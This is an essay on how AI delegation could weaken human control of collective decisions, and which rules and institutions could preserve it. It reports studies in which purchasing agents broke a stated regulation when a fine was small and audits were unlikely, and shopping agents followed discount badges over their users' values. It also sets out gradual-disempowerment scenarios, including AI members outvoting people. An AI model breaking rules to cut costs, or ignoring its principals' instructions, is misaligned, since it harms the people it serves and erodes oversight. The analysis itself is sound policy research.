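Suppose five people sit on a town's heating committee and decide by majority. Any three of them can pass a proposal, so there are ten possible winning groups of three. The committee then gives votes to four AI systems that are good at forecasting costs, and a proposal now needs five of nine votes. The four AI systems can pass a proposal with the support of any one person. The people can pass one without an AI vote only if all five agree, which is one of the 126 possible winning groups of five.

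The minimal coalitions have grown from three members to five, but they contain an average of only 2.8 people. Their size alone would misleadingly suggest that the committee now needs wider agreement, so it also matters who the members are.

The committee might add the AI members one at a time, each for a good reason.

| AI members | Votes needed | People needed to win without AI votes | People the AI members need to win |
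|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | Impossible | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | Impossible | 0 |

No single addition of an AI member looks drastic, but after the fifth, the people can't pass anything by themselves, and after the sixth, the AI members can pass measures without any human votes.

How much influence each person loses depends on whether the AI members vote alike. A person's vote changes the result only when the other members are evenly split. If everyone voted as though tossing a coin, this would happen 37.5% of the time on the original committee and 27.3% of the time with four independent AI members. If the four always voted the same way, perhaps because they run on the same model, it would happen only 6.3% of the time. In that case, about two-thirds of the loss would come from the AI members voting together.

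A town that refuses to give AI systems any votes could still lose some human control over its decisions. On a committee of nine people, four members who always follow the same AI's advice have the same effect as four AI members. People can also lose influence when the committee lets software approve routine applications, because no member votes on those.

Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If the AI members formed that coalition, people could still attend, argue and vote, but they could never change a result. Whether people have lost control therefore depends on who belongs to the coalition. For example, five people who act only when they all agree also have a single minimal coalition, which consists of all five.

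The numbers for the heating committee follow from its voting rule, but they don't show how many real committees are losing human control in this way, or whether such a committee would make worse decisions. Four AI members with excellent judgement might serve the town well for years, even though the people had become almost unable to overrule them.

### Options that nobody sees

Someone with agenda control can influence a decision without voting, by choosing which options people consider. The agent acting for the couple with the broken boiler would have exercised this control if it had asked only gas engineers for quotes.

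Suppose the five people, now without AI members, must choose between a playground (A), a garden (B) and a car park (C) for an empty piece of land. Three members rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. The playground beats each of the other options by three votes to two. But the committee has asked an AI system to draw up a shortlist, and the system leaves out the playground, perhaps because earlier committees rejected playgrounds. The garden then beats the car park by five votes to nil.

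Three members got their second choice and don't know that they could have had their first. The minutes record a unanimous decision, which looks more democratic than a three-to-two vote. Even if all five members wanted the playground, they couldn't vote for it unless somebody put it back on the list. A simple count of decisive coalitions wouldn't show this loss, because any three members can still choose between the garden and the car park.

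With only three options, somebody would probably remember the playground. Omissions are much harder to notice when a system picks five proposals out of four hundred. Human officials also leave things out, sometimes on purpose, but an official draws up the list for one town, while the same AI system could leave out playgrounds in a thousand towns.

Residents and officials can together produce this kind of agenda control even when each acts sensibly. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, point out that officials often treat a clear, well-argued letter as a rough sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. If agents write everyone's letters, officials lose that sign, even when every writer is real and every letter is honest.

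Suppose a town normally gets 40 letters about a planning proposal, and a clerk spends five minutes on each. That takes less than half a day. When agents make it easy to write, 4,000 letters arrive, and reading them would take the clerk more than eight working weeks. The council asks an AI system to summarise them, and the councillors discuss only what is in the summary. More residents have written to the council than before, but the AI system's summary now determines which of their concerns the councillors hear about.

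Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess such effects. But a falling rate of overrides can be hard to interpret, since people may have stopped paying attention or the AI's advice may have improved. In the playground case, people never overrode the AI, because they agreed with the best option it gave them.

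### When everyone gets the same advice

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" to cover both having an AI agent act and following an AI's advice on something important without much checking or thought. If many people consult similar systems, their decisions may become more alike than their own values and circumstances would make them.

A group can make worse decisions this way even if the AI improves each member's judgement. Suppose the five committee members must judge which of two heating systems will cost the town less. Each member is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An AI is right 80% of the time.

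| Members who follow the same AI | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| 1 | 86.3% |
| 2 | 84.7% |
| 3 or more | 80.0% |

Each member of the five-person committee who switches to the AI's answer is right more often than before. The first switch also makes the committee more accurate, because the other four can still outvote the AI when it is wrong. The second switch makes the committee slightly less accurate, and once three members have switched, the committee does whatever the AI recommends. Before anyone switched, the group was more reliable than the AI, even though each member had worse judgement, because the five rarely all made the same mistake.

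Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno compare this danger to "algorithmic monoculture", a term that Kleinberg and Raghavan used in 2021. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that many decision-makers using one algorithm can make society worse off, even when the algorithm makes each of them more accurate. A shared AI can also improve collective decisions. If the AI in the example were right 90% of the time, the town would do better to follow it than to rely on its five members. But the AI has to be better than the group, and each person usually compares it only with their own judgment.

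Some evidence suggests that AI makes people's work more alike. In controlled studies that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite, people who used generative AI often produced better or more original stories and ideas individually, but the results varied less from person to person. Findings about short stories may not hold for decisions about medical treatment or voting. Most studies of AI advice on health, law and money ask people what they have done or would be willing to do, and don't observe whether they follow the advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that nobody yet knows how common it is for people to delegate such decisions to AI.

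Decisions will probably converge most when a few companies dominate, their systems give similar advice, and people have few alternatives. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) also warns that, with agentic AI, a few companies and models could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Voters can't remove a model that takes more risks than they like, as they could a president.

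Competition could preserve some of the variety. If each committee member followed a different AI, each right 80% of the time and making mistakes independently, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time. But competing agents may run on the same model under different names, and separate models may have learned from much the same text. A town choosing its advisers would therefore need to compare their mistakes. Models from the same developer can still give different advice, as when three models from one company disagreed about which coffee to buy.

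AI advice can also bring more people into a decision. A committee member who drives a bus all day may have no time to read a 300-page budget. If an agent helps her find and understand an expensive item, she can challenge the treasurer where she would once have stayed quiet. The committee then gains her judgement, as long as she forms her own view and doesn't just read out the agent's.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think AI could increase diversity by giving people information and expertise they couldn't otherwise afford. They also warn that the benefits may be uneven. A wealthy family might use an agent to check its lawyer's advice, while a poor family might use one in place of a lawyer. The poor family may still be better off than with no advice, but it is less likely to discover a mistake.

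### Moving decisions to the centre

Local variety also has a traditional defence in economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. A baker knows that her customers want rye bread on Fridays and that the mill delivers late when it rains. She should therefore decide what to bake, and she can learn enough about the rest of the economy from prices.

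Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that very capable AI could reverse this conclusion. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarizes their argument that AI could make local knowledge "alienable", meaning that someone else can extract it and use it elsewhere. A central decision-maker could then combine knowledge from everywhere and do better than a market of separate decisions.

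Suppose the baker belongs to a chain and saves an hour a day by letting an AI system record her sales and order her flour. The system soon predicts Friday's demand for rye better than she does, and headquarters, which has the records of two hundred bakeries, starts to set the menu for all of them. Headquarters used to leave the menu to her because she knew best what would sell, and she lost that decision by sharing what she knew. Personal agents could gather shoppers' knowledge in the same way, such as the price at which someone switches to cage-free eggs. Hayek thought no planner could collect this kind of information.

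If this is right, it strengthens the economic case for central control, but there are other reasons to leave decisions with people. Some of the information a planner would need doesn't exist yet, because people often work out what they want while deciding. People may also mislead a planner, just as neighbours exaggerate how much they like their stoves. A bakery that tries an odd recipe can also teach other bakeries something that isn't in any of their records.

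The argument also assumes AI far more capable than today's. Brynjolfsson and his fellow editors, who organised the conference where economists presented this work, asked them to make that assumption and consider what would follow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn about the concentration of power. If central control becomes more efficient, it will matter even more who controls the AI.

### When institutions stop needing people

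*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from particular decisions to the economy, culture and government. It argues that these systems serve people partly because people vote, buy and complain, but also because the systems can't function without them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and businesses need workers and customers. People can refuse to cooperate, which gives them some power even where they have no vote.

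Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on ordinary people and 20% from companies that run on AI. If people all pay about the same amount and a tenth of them stop paying in protest, the government loses 8% of its revenue. If those companies provide 80% and people provide 20%, the government loses 2% from the same protest. People still have the right to vote, but the government has less reason to listen to them between elections.

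Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about force. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator needs many people willing to obey. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would need fewer such people. People could also lose control over the law if AI systems write rules too complicated for them to understand without another AI system.

Human control can weaken without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. An office replaces its clerks because software is cheaper, and a minister asks an AI system to draft a law because that is faster. A company or country that holds back may lose to rivals that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, especially if only some countries adopt them.

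They also argue that fixing one institution can put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would have enough to live on, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. That would make it more important, and perhaps harder, for them to keep control of the state.

The historical part of the argument has some support. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens, and work suggesting that governments extended political rights partly because they needed taxes and soldiers. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so other things besides dependence on taxpayers can keep a government responsive. The claim that AI will weaken people's influence across a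 whole society is a forecast, and it depends on AI replacing people in most of the roles that give them leverage.

### A representative for everyone

As one remedy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that can argue for their interests and keep up with other AI systems. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a later piece by one of the same authors, argues that this would help a little but not enough.

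Delegation could weaken human control mainly because companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones than individuals could. Today a company relies on its employees to think, so a clever customer can sometimes outwit them. That will happen less often if the quality of an argument depends on how much computing power someone can buy.

Suppose an electricity company wants to add a charge of $30 a year to the bills of 100,000 customers. The charge would bring in $3 million a year, so the company could sensibly spend $1 million on AI to make its case to the regulator. No customer would sensibly spend more than about $30 to oppose it. If every customer contributed $11, they could outspend the company, but each would rather let the others pay.

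Weaker agents got worse deals in Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, but selling a used bicycle is very different from influencing a regulator. The post's author says that nobody has a good theory of how differences in ability affect the deals AI systems reach, and that a lack of money had stopped nearly all experiments on the question.

Even if everyone had equally capable agents, a company's agents could share information and work towards one goal, while individuals' agents would serve people who want different things. A reader of the post objected that agents acting for people with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. That seems right for the electricity charge, which every customer wants to avoid. Agents could collect conditional pledges of $11, though these wouldn't stop free riders. The same customers would be harder to unite over where to build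 a power station.

Another reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI to debate for them in one giant parliament. This would prevent the rich from buying better representation there, but whoever designed the AI systems and the rules of debate would have great power over the result. The post's author also concludes that people need something like a state that works to empower its citizens. People would have to keep control of that state, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose that control.

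### Can people take back control?

Delegation is often easy to reverse. A shopper whose agent buys bad coffee can go back to choosing her own, and a council can cancel a contract for software that writes poor summaries. A delegation therefore need not be a permanent loss of control, but groups can find it much harder than individuals to change course.

Any three of the heating committee's five original members could have voted to admit all four AI systems at once. Removing the systems would then take five of the nine votes. If the systems voted to stay, one person who liked the arrangement could block the other four people. The committee could have avoided this by letting only people vote on membership, but it would have had to make that rule while people still had enough votes to pass it.

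Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover control in the end state he and Moon describe. AI systems would have to agree to give it back. People might no longer have the skills to use it. Removing AI from many connected institutions could also be very expensive, even if nobody resisted. A town that had dismissed its planners and thrown away their procedures couldn't restore its planning department with one vote.

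A whole community might also lose knowledge that no individual can easily replace. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model decisions that require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of a person's own situation. In the model, people add to the shared knowledge when they make an effort to learn, and agentic AI gives them less reason to do so. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, explains that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall. When agentic AI is very accurate, however, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. The model can also have a tipping point, where a small further loss of knowledge may have a large effect. These results come from a theoretical model, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

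Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues from sociology that people will resist long before they reach such an end state. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include many ways for a loss of control to reinforce itself but none for people's reactions to slow it down. In his view, societies interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go through. He expects conflict over AI to begin before the most powerful systems arrive, because people will react to what they think is coming.

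Amazon and eBay have already shown some resistance by restricting outside shopping agents, although they were protecting their own businesses at least as much as their customers' freedom to choose. Public awareness is growing too. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explains gradual disempowerment to a general audience and describes the fear that people will become thoughtless "approvers" of what AI does.

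Jedlička is right that a forecast should include such reactions, but he doesn't show that they would come in time or make things better. He uses history mainly to illustrate patterns, and says that AI need not repeat them. Kulveit and colleagues also think AI could weaken resistance itself, for example by helping a government predict and prevent protests. So the disagreement depends largely on whether people notice what they are losing while they can still act.

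A clerk who loses her job to software knows what has happened, and may join a union or vote for another party. The three committee members who wanted a playground have no such reason to object, because they think they took part in a unanimous decision and don't know they lost anything. They might have caught the omission if they had written down what they wanted before opening the shortlist. Boudreaux takes a similar precaution. He feels that AI has increased his agency, since he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make, but he sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

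## How can collective decisions bind personal agents?

Even if a town's residents keep control of their decisions and vote to clean up the air, their personal agents will still look for the cheapest heater, because each agent works for one household rather than the town.

The town could put a charge on dirty heaters, set a standard that they fail, make the clean heater the default, or place a legal duty on agents and the companies that provide them. A charge or a standard changes the options an agent finds, so it works even if the agent has no information about the vote. Defaults and legal duties depend much more on how the agent behaves.

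### A charge on the dirtier heater

Without a rule, a dirty heater leaves a household $99.70 better off, so a loyal agent buys it. If the town adds a charge of $300, the full cost of the damage, the same heater leaves the household $200.30 worse off, and the agent buys the clean one. The charge changes the agent's choice without making it less loyal or requiring anyone to persuade the household to be generous.

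Any charge above $99.70 would have changed this household's choice, but the town should charge the full $300 because households differ. Suppose 20 of them live in old houses where a clean heater needs new pipes, so the dirty one saves them $500. Their agents will buy the dirty heater and pay the charge. This is the right result because the $500 saving is larger than the $300 of damage. The town collects $6,000, enough to pay every household $6 for the smoke from those 20 heaters.

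A charge works only as well as the town's estimate of the damage. If officials set it at $60, an ordinary household still gains $39.70 from the dirty heater, so its agent buys that heater. Agents will also be good at finding ways to avoid a charge. If a shop in the next town sells the heater without the charge and delivers it for $40, few people would look there, but nearly every agent would. The town would do better to collect the charge when the heater is installed. A poor family in an old house may struggle to pay either $300 for the charge or $500 for the clean heater, and a $6 payment hardly helps.

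### A limit on what people can install

Under a product standard, the town bans new heaters that emit more than a set amount. The agent buys the cheapest suitable heater that meets the standard. The household can still choose any other heater that meets it, but can't pay to exceed the limit.

For ordinary households, the standard has the same result as the charge. But the 20 households in old houses each lose $500 to prevent $300 of damage, so the town is $4,000 worse off than with the charge. In return, the town can be surer of getting rid of the smoke, because a ban doesn't depend on guessing how much each household saves. If the town guesses wrong and sets the charge too low, most of the dirty heaters stay in place.

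A standard gives agents no reason to do better than it requires. Suppose the limit is 10 grams of soot an hour. If one heater emits 9 grams and another emits 1 gram but costs $5 more, a loyal agent will normally buy the first. Manufacturers then have good reason to build heaters that only just pass. A charge for each gram would keep rewarding cleaner designs.

The town's rule also has to cover heaters from elsewhere. California's first law on hen cages still let shops sell eggs from caged hens in other states, and agents that search the whole web would make such gaps easier to use.

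### A default the household can change

A default is what people get unless they ask for something else. Ebeling and Lotz's *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs* (2015) tested one in a randomised trial in Germany. About 40,000 households buying electricity contracts online saw a box for electricity entirely from renewable sources, which was already ticked for half of them. Green electricity cost an average household about €10 a year extra, according to Lotz in Scientific American's *The Power of the Nudge to Change Our Energy Future*. About 7% of households bought it when the box was empty, compared with roughly 70% when it was already ticked.

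Only a small part of the effect seems to come from people failing to notice the box. The researchers took 290 Americans through the same screens for an imaginary purchase and asked some of them afterwards what they had chosen. Of those who had kept the green default, 84% remembered their choice. People may behave differently, though, when they are really moving house.

Local support for the Green party predicted who bought green electricity only when the box for it started unticked. When the box was already ticked, most people bought it whatever the politics of their area. Lotz warned in Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices* that green power was extremely cheap in the trial, and that the result might not hold where it costs more. A default might therefore work less well for a clean heater that costs an extra $100.

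Some people also pay for things they don't want. In *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019) studied a Swiss city with a single electricity supplier. In 2013 the supplier gave everyone a moderately green, moderately expensive contract unless they chose one of four others. Four years later, the researchers asked households which of the five they would choose with no default, and compared 1,362 responses with the contracts people had. Poorer households were often paying more than they wanted to, while some richer ones would have chosen a greener contract.

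The default reduced emissions, but Ghesla and colleagues say it acts "like a hidden tax on the poor". They also found that its cost to consumers seemed higher than some estimates of the damage that the avoided emissions would have done. Answering a survey costs nothing, so some richer households may have exaggerated how much they would pay.

These studies involved people, who often leave a box ticked because changing it is a bother. It is no bother for an agent, so one told to find the cheapest contract should untick the box every time. If 70% of the town's 1,000 households kept the default of a clean heater, there would be 300 dirty heaters, compared with 1,000 if every household's agent overrode the default.

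The town could ask providers to put the default in the agent instead. For example, the agent might choose the cleaner heater if it costs at most $100 more, unless its principal says otherwise. People who never change their settings would then keep the default. The agent could also avoid some of the harm that Ghesla and colleagues found by asking whether a household can afford the extra cost or wants to pay for an even greener option.

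It should also explain the default. *Beyond Standard Defaults* reports three studies in which people resisted defaults less when given a reason for them, and so made more green purchases.

Even a well-designed default doesn't bind anyone. A household can still buy the dirty heater to save $100, so a default suits a town that wants less smoke but hasn't decided to require it.

### A duty on the agent or its provider

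Some harm depends on how people use a product. A town might allow wood stoves but forbid anyone to light them on still winter days, when smoke hangs in the valley. A standard for how stoves are built can't restrict their use to certain days, but an agent that runs a household's heating can check the forecast. The town could require providers to build agents that won't light the stove on those days. It could also require agents to refuse to order a heater that the household has no right to install.

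| Rule | What a loyal agent buys for an ordinary household | What it buys for a household in an old house |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Dirty heater | Dirty heater |
| $300 charge | Clean heater | Dirty heater, with the charge |
| Product standard | Clean heater | Clean heater, at an extra $500 |
| Clean default | Dirty heater, if told to find the cheapest | Dirty heater, if told to find the cheapest |
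| Legal duty to refuse dirty heaters | Clean heater | Clean heater, unless the law makes an exception |

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a much more general duty. They expect that agents will eventually be able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer, including committing crimes and other legal wrongs, so they argue that developers should design agents to obey the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that agents should do so even when someone instructs them not to. Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that obeying the law would take priority over an agent's other goals, and that the agent would have legal duties without the rights of a legal person.

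Even if the agent has duties, the town needs someone it can punish, and software has no money to pay a fine. A duty on the provider is more practical, because the provider can change millions of agents at once. It may also be easier to enforce, since an inspector might find 500 illegal orders in one company's records but would have to find the heaters house by house. But Kolt warns that ordinary monitoring and enforcement may not work well for agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

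A commenter on O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* objected that if a law is obviously good, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. In the heater example, a personal agent might not, because even a household that voted for the ban gains by buying the dirty heater. O'Keefe also said he wanted agents to follow a defined set of laws, not all of them. That makes the proposal more workable, but someone has to choose the laws.

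Strict obedience could also make ordinary rules harsher than anyone intended. Officials often overlook a small breach when there is a good reason for it. If a baby is ill and the stove is the only source of heat, a sensible inspector would let the family light it on a still day, but an agent might refuse unless the town had written an exception into the rule.

Bad laws are a more serious problem, because agents that follow every law would carry out a dictator's laws too. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are especially concerned about agents with government power. If these agents followed the law, they could refuse an official's illegal order, but they would not protect against officials who can rewrite the law.

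### What agents do when obeying costs more

Hernandez Delgado also questions whether law-following agents are technically feasible. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 AI models as a company's purchasing assistant. Each model had to choose a printer toner supplier. Three suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100. The only two with an environmental management certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, delivered later and offered slightly lower quality. The assistant's standing instructions were to keep costs down and get good delivery times. They also included one of several descriptions of a state environmental regulation.

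| How the instructions described the rule | Certified supplier chosen, average of 12 models | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|
| Certified suppliers required, no penalty mentioned | 98% | 83% |
| Certified suppliers required, $2,400 fine, audit unlikely | 84% | 34% |
| Regulation exists, no penalty mentioned | 70% | 19% |
| Certified suppliers not mandatory, $7,200 fine, audit likely | 73% | 18% |

The models nearly always obeyed a plain requirement. Mentioning a small fine made some of them obey much less often, because choosing the cheapest supplier saved $2,400 and the company would probably never pay the fine. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, but five models still obeyed every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study in which a daycare began fining parents who came late, and more parents came late because they saw the fine as a price. This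 suggests that agents' instructions should state a rule as a requirement, and that any fine should be the provider's concern.

In the last row, where the fine was $7,200, the certified supplier was the cheaper choice if the chance of paying the fine was more than one in three. Yet three models chose a certified supplier less than half the time. Faster delivery may explain some of this, but agents evidently can't be relied on to work out what an uncertain penalty is worth. This matters for the town's charge, because agents have much less to work out when a charge appears in the price.

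Managers could also get the models to break the rule by asking them to save money. This is worrying for personal agents, because their principals often ask them to save money. But the rule appeared in the models' stated reasons in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so an auditor who read those reasons could find most cases.

These were business assistants making one kind of purchase, and most ran on models that companies can adapt. Today's strongest agents may do better, though benchmark scores didn't predict which of the 12 would obey.

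Agents also stray from their users' ethical instructions. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had four web agents shop and book travel on copies of real websites for an imaginary user with a stated value or preference. The instructions usually made a difference. For example, agents working for someone who cared about nature and other people's welfare tended to buy organic products. But a discount badge often had more influence than the instructions. Some agents mentioned sustainability in their reasoning and then bought whatever was discounted. Agents told to be frugal chose headphones with a discount badge even when similar ones without a badge cost less.

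These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be harder to distract. If they aren't, a household could ask for a clean heater and its agent could buy a dirty one because of a red "deal" label. A town that relied on agents' defaults would have the same problem. A ban on dirty heaters would avoid it, because shops would have only clean ones to discount.

### Refuse, warn or comply

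When a user wants something that harms other people, the agent's response should depend largely on whether the community has already decided the matter. If a town has banned dirty heaters, the agent should refuse to order one and explain why. It shouldn't pretend the heater is out of stock, because then the user couldn't correct the agent if it was wrong about the law, or trust what it said about anything else.

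An agent can refuse a request without reporting the household to the town. The agent may know about its principal's debts, illnesses and arguments, and people would soon stop telling it things if it passed on every bad idea. The case for an exception is stronger when someone's life is in danger.

If the dirty heater is legal, the agent should normally buy it after giving at most one warning. The agent could say that the heater saves the household $100 and does about $300 of damage, nearly all of it to the neighbours. Some households would change their minds. If the agent refused, its provider would be imposing a rule that nobody in the town had voted for. The household could also switch to another company's agent, so the refusal might not reduce the smoke.

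When the law is unclear, the agent should stop at an approval checkpoint. Suppose a house stands on the edge of the smoke-control area and two official maps conflict. An agent that always relied on the cheaper interpretation would often break the law, and its principal might have to pay the fine. The agent should show the household both maps and suggest asking the town.

This approach works badly when the law doesn't yet cover a new kind of harm. The agents that take every cancelled clinic appointment at midnight, for example, may not break any rule. A provider can reasonably stop its agents from causing grave and obvious harm without waiting for a law, but it is less justified in deciding for everyone else when the harm is less obvious.

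### Who should write an agent's default values?

The law and the user's instructions leave many choices open, and the agent has to settle them. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave six models and 100 Americans a choice of four flights, where the one with the lowest emissions cost more. Twenty-eight percent of the Americans chose that flight. The models, which are now old, knew nothing about the traveller's values, yet two chose it about half the time and two never did. Changing the order of the options also changed the models' choices, which suggests that some of their apparent values were little more than habits.

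When their instructions included no values, the web agents that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested tended to choose cheap and popular products, and all the headphones they chose were in the cheapest quarter. So a provider gives its agents default values even if it doesn't mean to.

Providers' staff don't agree on what those values should be. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell agents. One scenario was about how a purchasing agent should treat environmental harm by default. Across the scenarios, some interviewees mainly stressed the law and the customer's freedom to decide, and others stressed technical safeguards and human review. A third group thought providers should promote the good of society, and one of them said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." Eleven people are too few to show how common each view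 is.

Roberts and Zarrin also cite a 2022 survey in which AI practitioners gave more weight to fairness and dignity than the American public did, and less to safety, privacy and performance. Letting providers set default values therefore gives unusual influence to a group whose priorities differ from other people's.

Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, would give users much more control. They argue that an agent should faithfully serve its user, because values designed by a large company will probably serve the company. They expect a broader balance of interests to emerge as people's agents negotiate. This makes sense for coffee or headphones, but for smoke, free riders and holdouts can prevent a fair agreement even when every agent is faithful.

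Users also need a practical way to express their values. An agent should find out whether its own user would pay more for a greener product, by asking and by learning from their answers. As Arunasalam and colleagues point out, it shouldn't buy the product 60% of the time because 60% of people would pay more for it. Even a clear instruction may not be enough. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), one small model told to prioritise price chose the cheapest seller in only 70% of purchases, up from 48.4% without the instruction.

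In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) propose that people set agents' objectives explicitly and record them, so that others can identify the person responsible for what an agent does. They also want people, not more software, to lead the audits.

For the heaters, the public should decide the limits that bind everyone, and households should choose within them. The public could also require agents to ask users about choices that affect the neighbours. An agent might ask a new user how much extra they would pay for cleaner heating, instead of assuming they would pay nothing. Asking takes less than a minute and would avoid giving poor and rich households the same default, which is what the Swiss supplier did.

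Providers would still have to fill the remaining gaps, and they should publish how they do it. An independent tester should then check that the agents behave as their providers claim. The tester could give an agent the budgets and instructions of a thousand imaginary households, put discount badges on half of the dirty heaters, and count how many it buys.

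## Which institutions could keep people directing economic and social progress?

The public can set limits for personal agents only if it has a way to decide on them. Electing a council every four years doesn't settle questions such as how much soot a heater may emit, or what an agent should buy for someone who has given it no instructions. People have built other institutions to decide such questions, and some of these now use AI.

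An institution that keeps people in charge has to let them do four things:

- set the options, so that they can add a proposal that officials or software left out
- hear reasons, including good ones against their own view
- decide with effect, so that officials carry out the decision or explain in public why they won't
- reverse the decision later, which takes a procedure and people who still have the skills to use it

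An institution can do well on some of these and badly on others. The committee's unanimous vote for a garden took effect, but its members never had the chance to choose the playground.

### Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lot to study a public question and recommend an answer. Governments and other organisations have held more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* Most have 50 to 200 members, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*.

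Ireland's parliament set up an assembly in 2016 to consider several subjects, including abortion. The Eighth Amendment to the constitution gave a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which ruled out nearly all abortions. A polling company recruited 99 members to match the electorate in age, sex, class and region, and a judge chaired them. Over five weekends they questioned doctors and lawyers, heard from campaigners on both sides and from women who had faced the decision, and talked in small groups. In a secret ballot, 87% opposed keeping the amendment as it stood, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy.

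A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the amendment, and parliament legalised abortion up to 12 weeks that December. The assembly probably didn't change many voters' minds, since about three-quarters said in an exit poll that they had always known how they would vote. It may have mainly influenced politicians, who had avoided the subject for decades and now had evidence that ordinary people would support a change after hearing both sides.

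A later Irish assembly recommended that the constitution oblige the state to support people who care for relatives. The government put a weaker wording to voters in 2024, and nearly 74% rejected it. Many things affected that vote, but the text voters rejected was not one the assembly's members had chosen.

French President Emmanuel Macron called a climate convention after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a planned rise in fuel tax. Organisers telephoned random numbers and picked 150 people who together matched the population. Their task was to work out how France could cut its emissions by at least 40% from the 1990 level by 2030 while being fair to poorer people. The members met for seven long weekends from October 2019 to June 2020, where they questioned experts and lawyers helped them turn ideas into legal text. They split into five groups on subjects such as housing and travel,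 so each member studied only part of the package in depth. At the end they voted on the proposals in blocks and approved all but one, which would have cut the working week to 28 hours.

Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament or the voters, or to enact them directly as regulations. He dropped three of the 149 at once, including a lower speed limit on motorways. Others became law in a weaker form. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. When the members met again in early 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

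The Irish assembly's work on abortion probably had more effect than the French assembly's work because it produced a single question that only a referendum could settle. The French assembly produced a long list of proposals, and ministries and industries could contest each one separately. Politicians chose the subject in both countries, although the French members had a lot of freedom in what they proposed.

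### Dividing a public budget

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and decide how to spend part of a public budget. Porto Alegre, Brazil, began doing this in 1989. Neighbourhood meetings ranked needs such as sewers and clinics, and elected delegates who negotiated over the investment plan. Hundreds of other cities copied it, often replacing most of the meetings with an online vote.

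Some of the best evidence comes from a study by the economist Sónia Gonçalves of Brazilian municipalities from 1990 to 2004. Those that adopted participatory budgeting raised the share of spending on health and sanitation by two to three percentage points, and infant deaths fell by one to two per 1,000 infants. The study was observational, and mayors who introduced participatory budgeting may also have been more likely to want more clinics. But the money went where poor residents said they needed it, and better sanitation should reduce infant deaths.

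How a city counts votes matters too. Suppose 1,000 residents have $100,000 to spend on projects that cost $10,000 each. The 600 in the east all support ten eastern projects, and the 400 in the west all support ten western ones. If the city funds the most popular projects, the east gets all ten. A newer rule, the method of equal shares, gives each resident control of $100 and splits the cost of a project among its supporters. The easterners can then pay for six projects and the westerners for four. The Polish town of Wieliczka used this method in 2023. Unlike a simple majority vote on a road or a heater ban, it protects a minority without giving it a veto.

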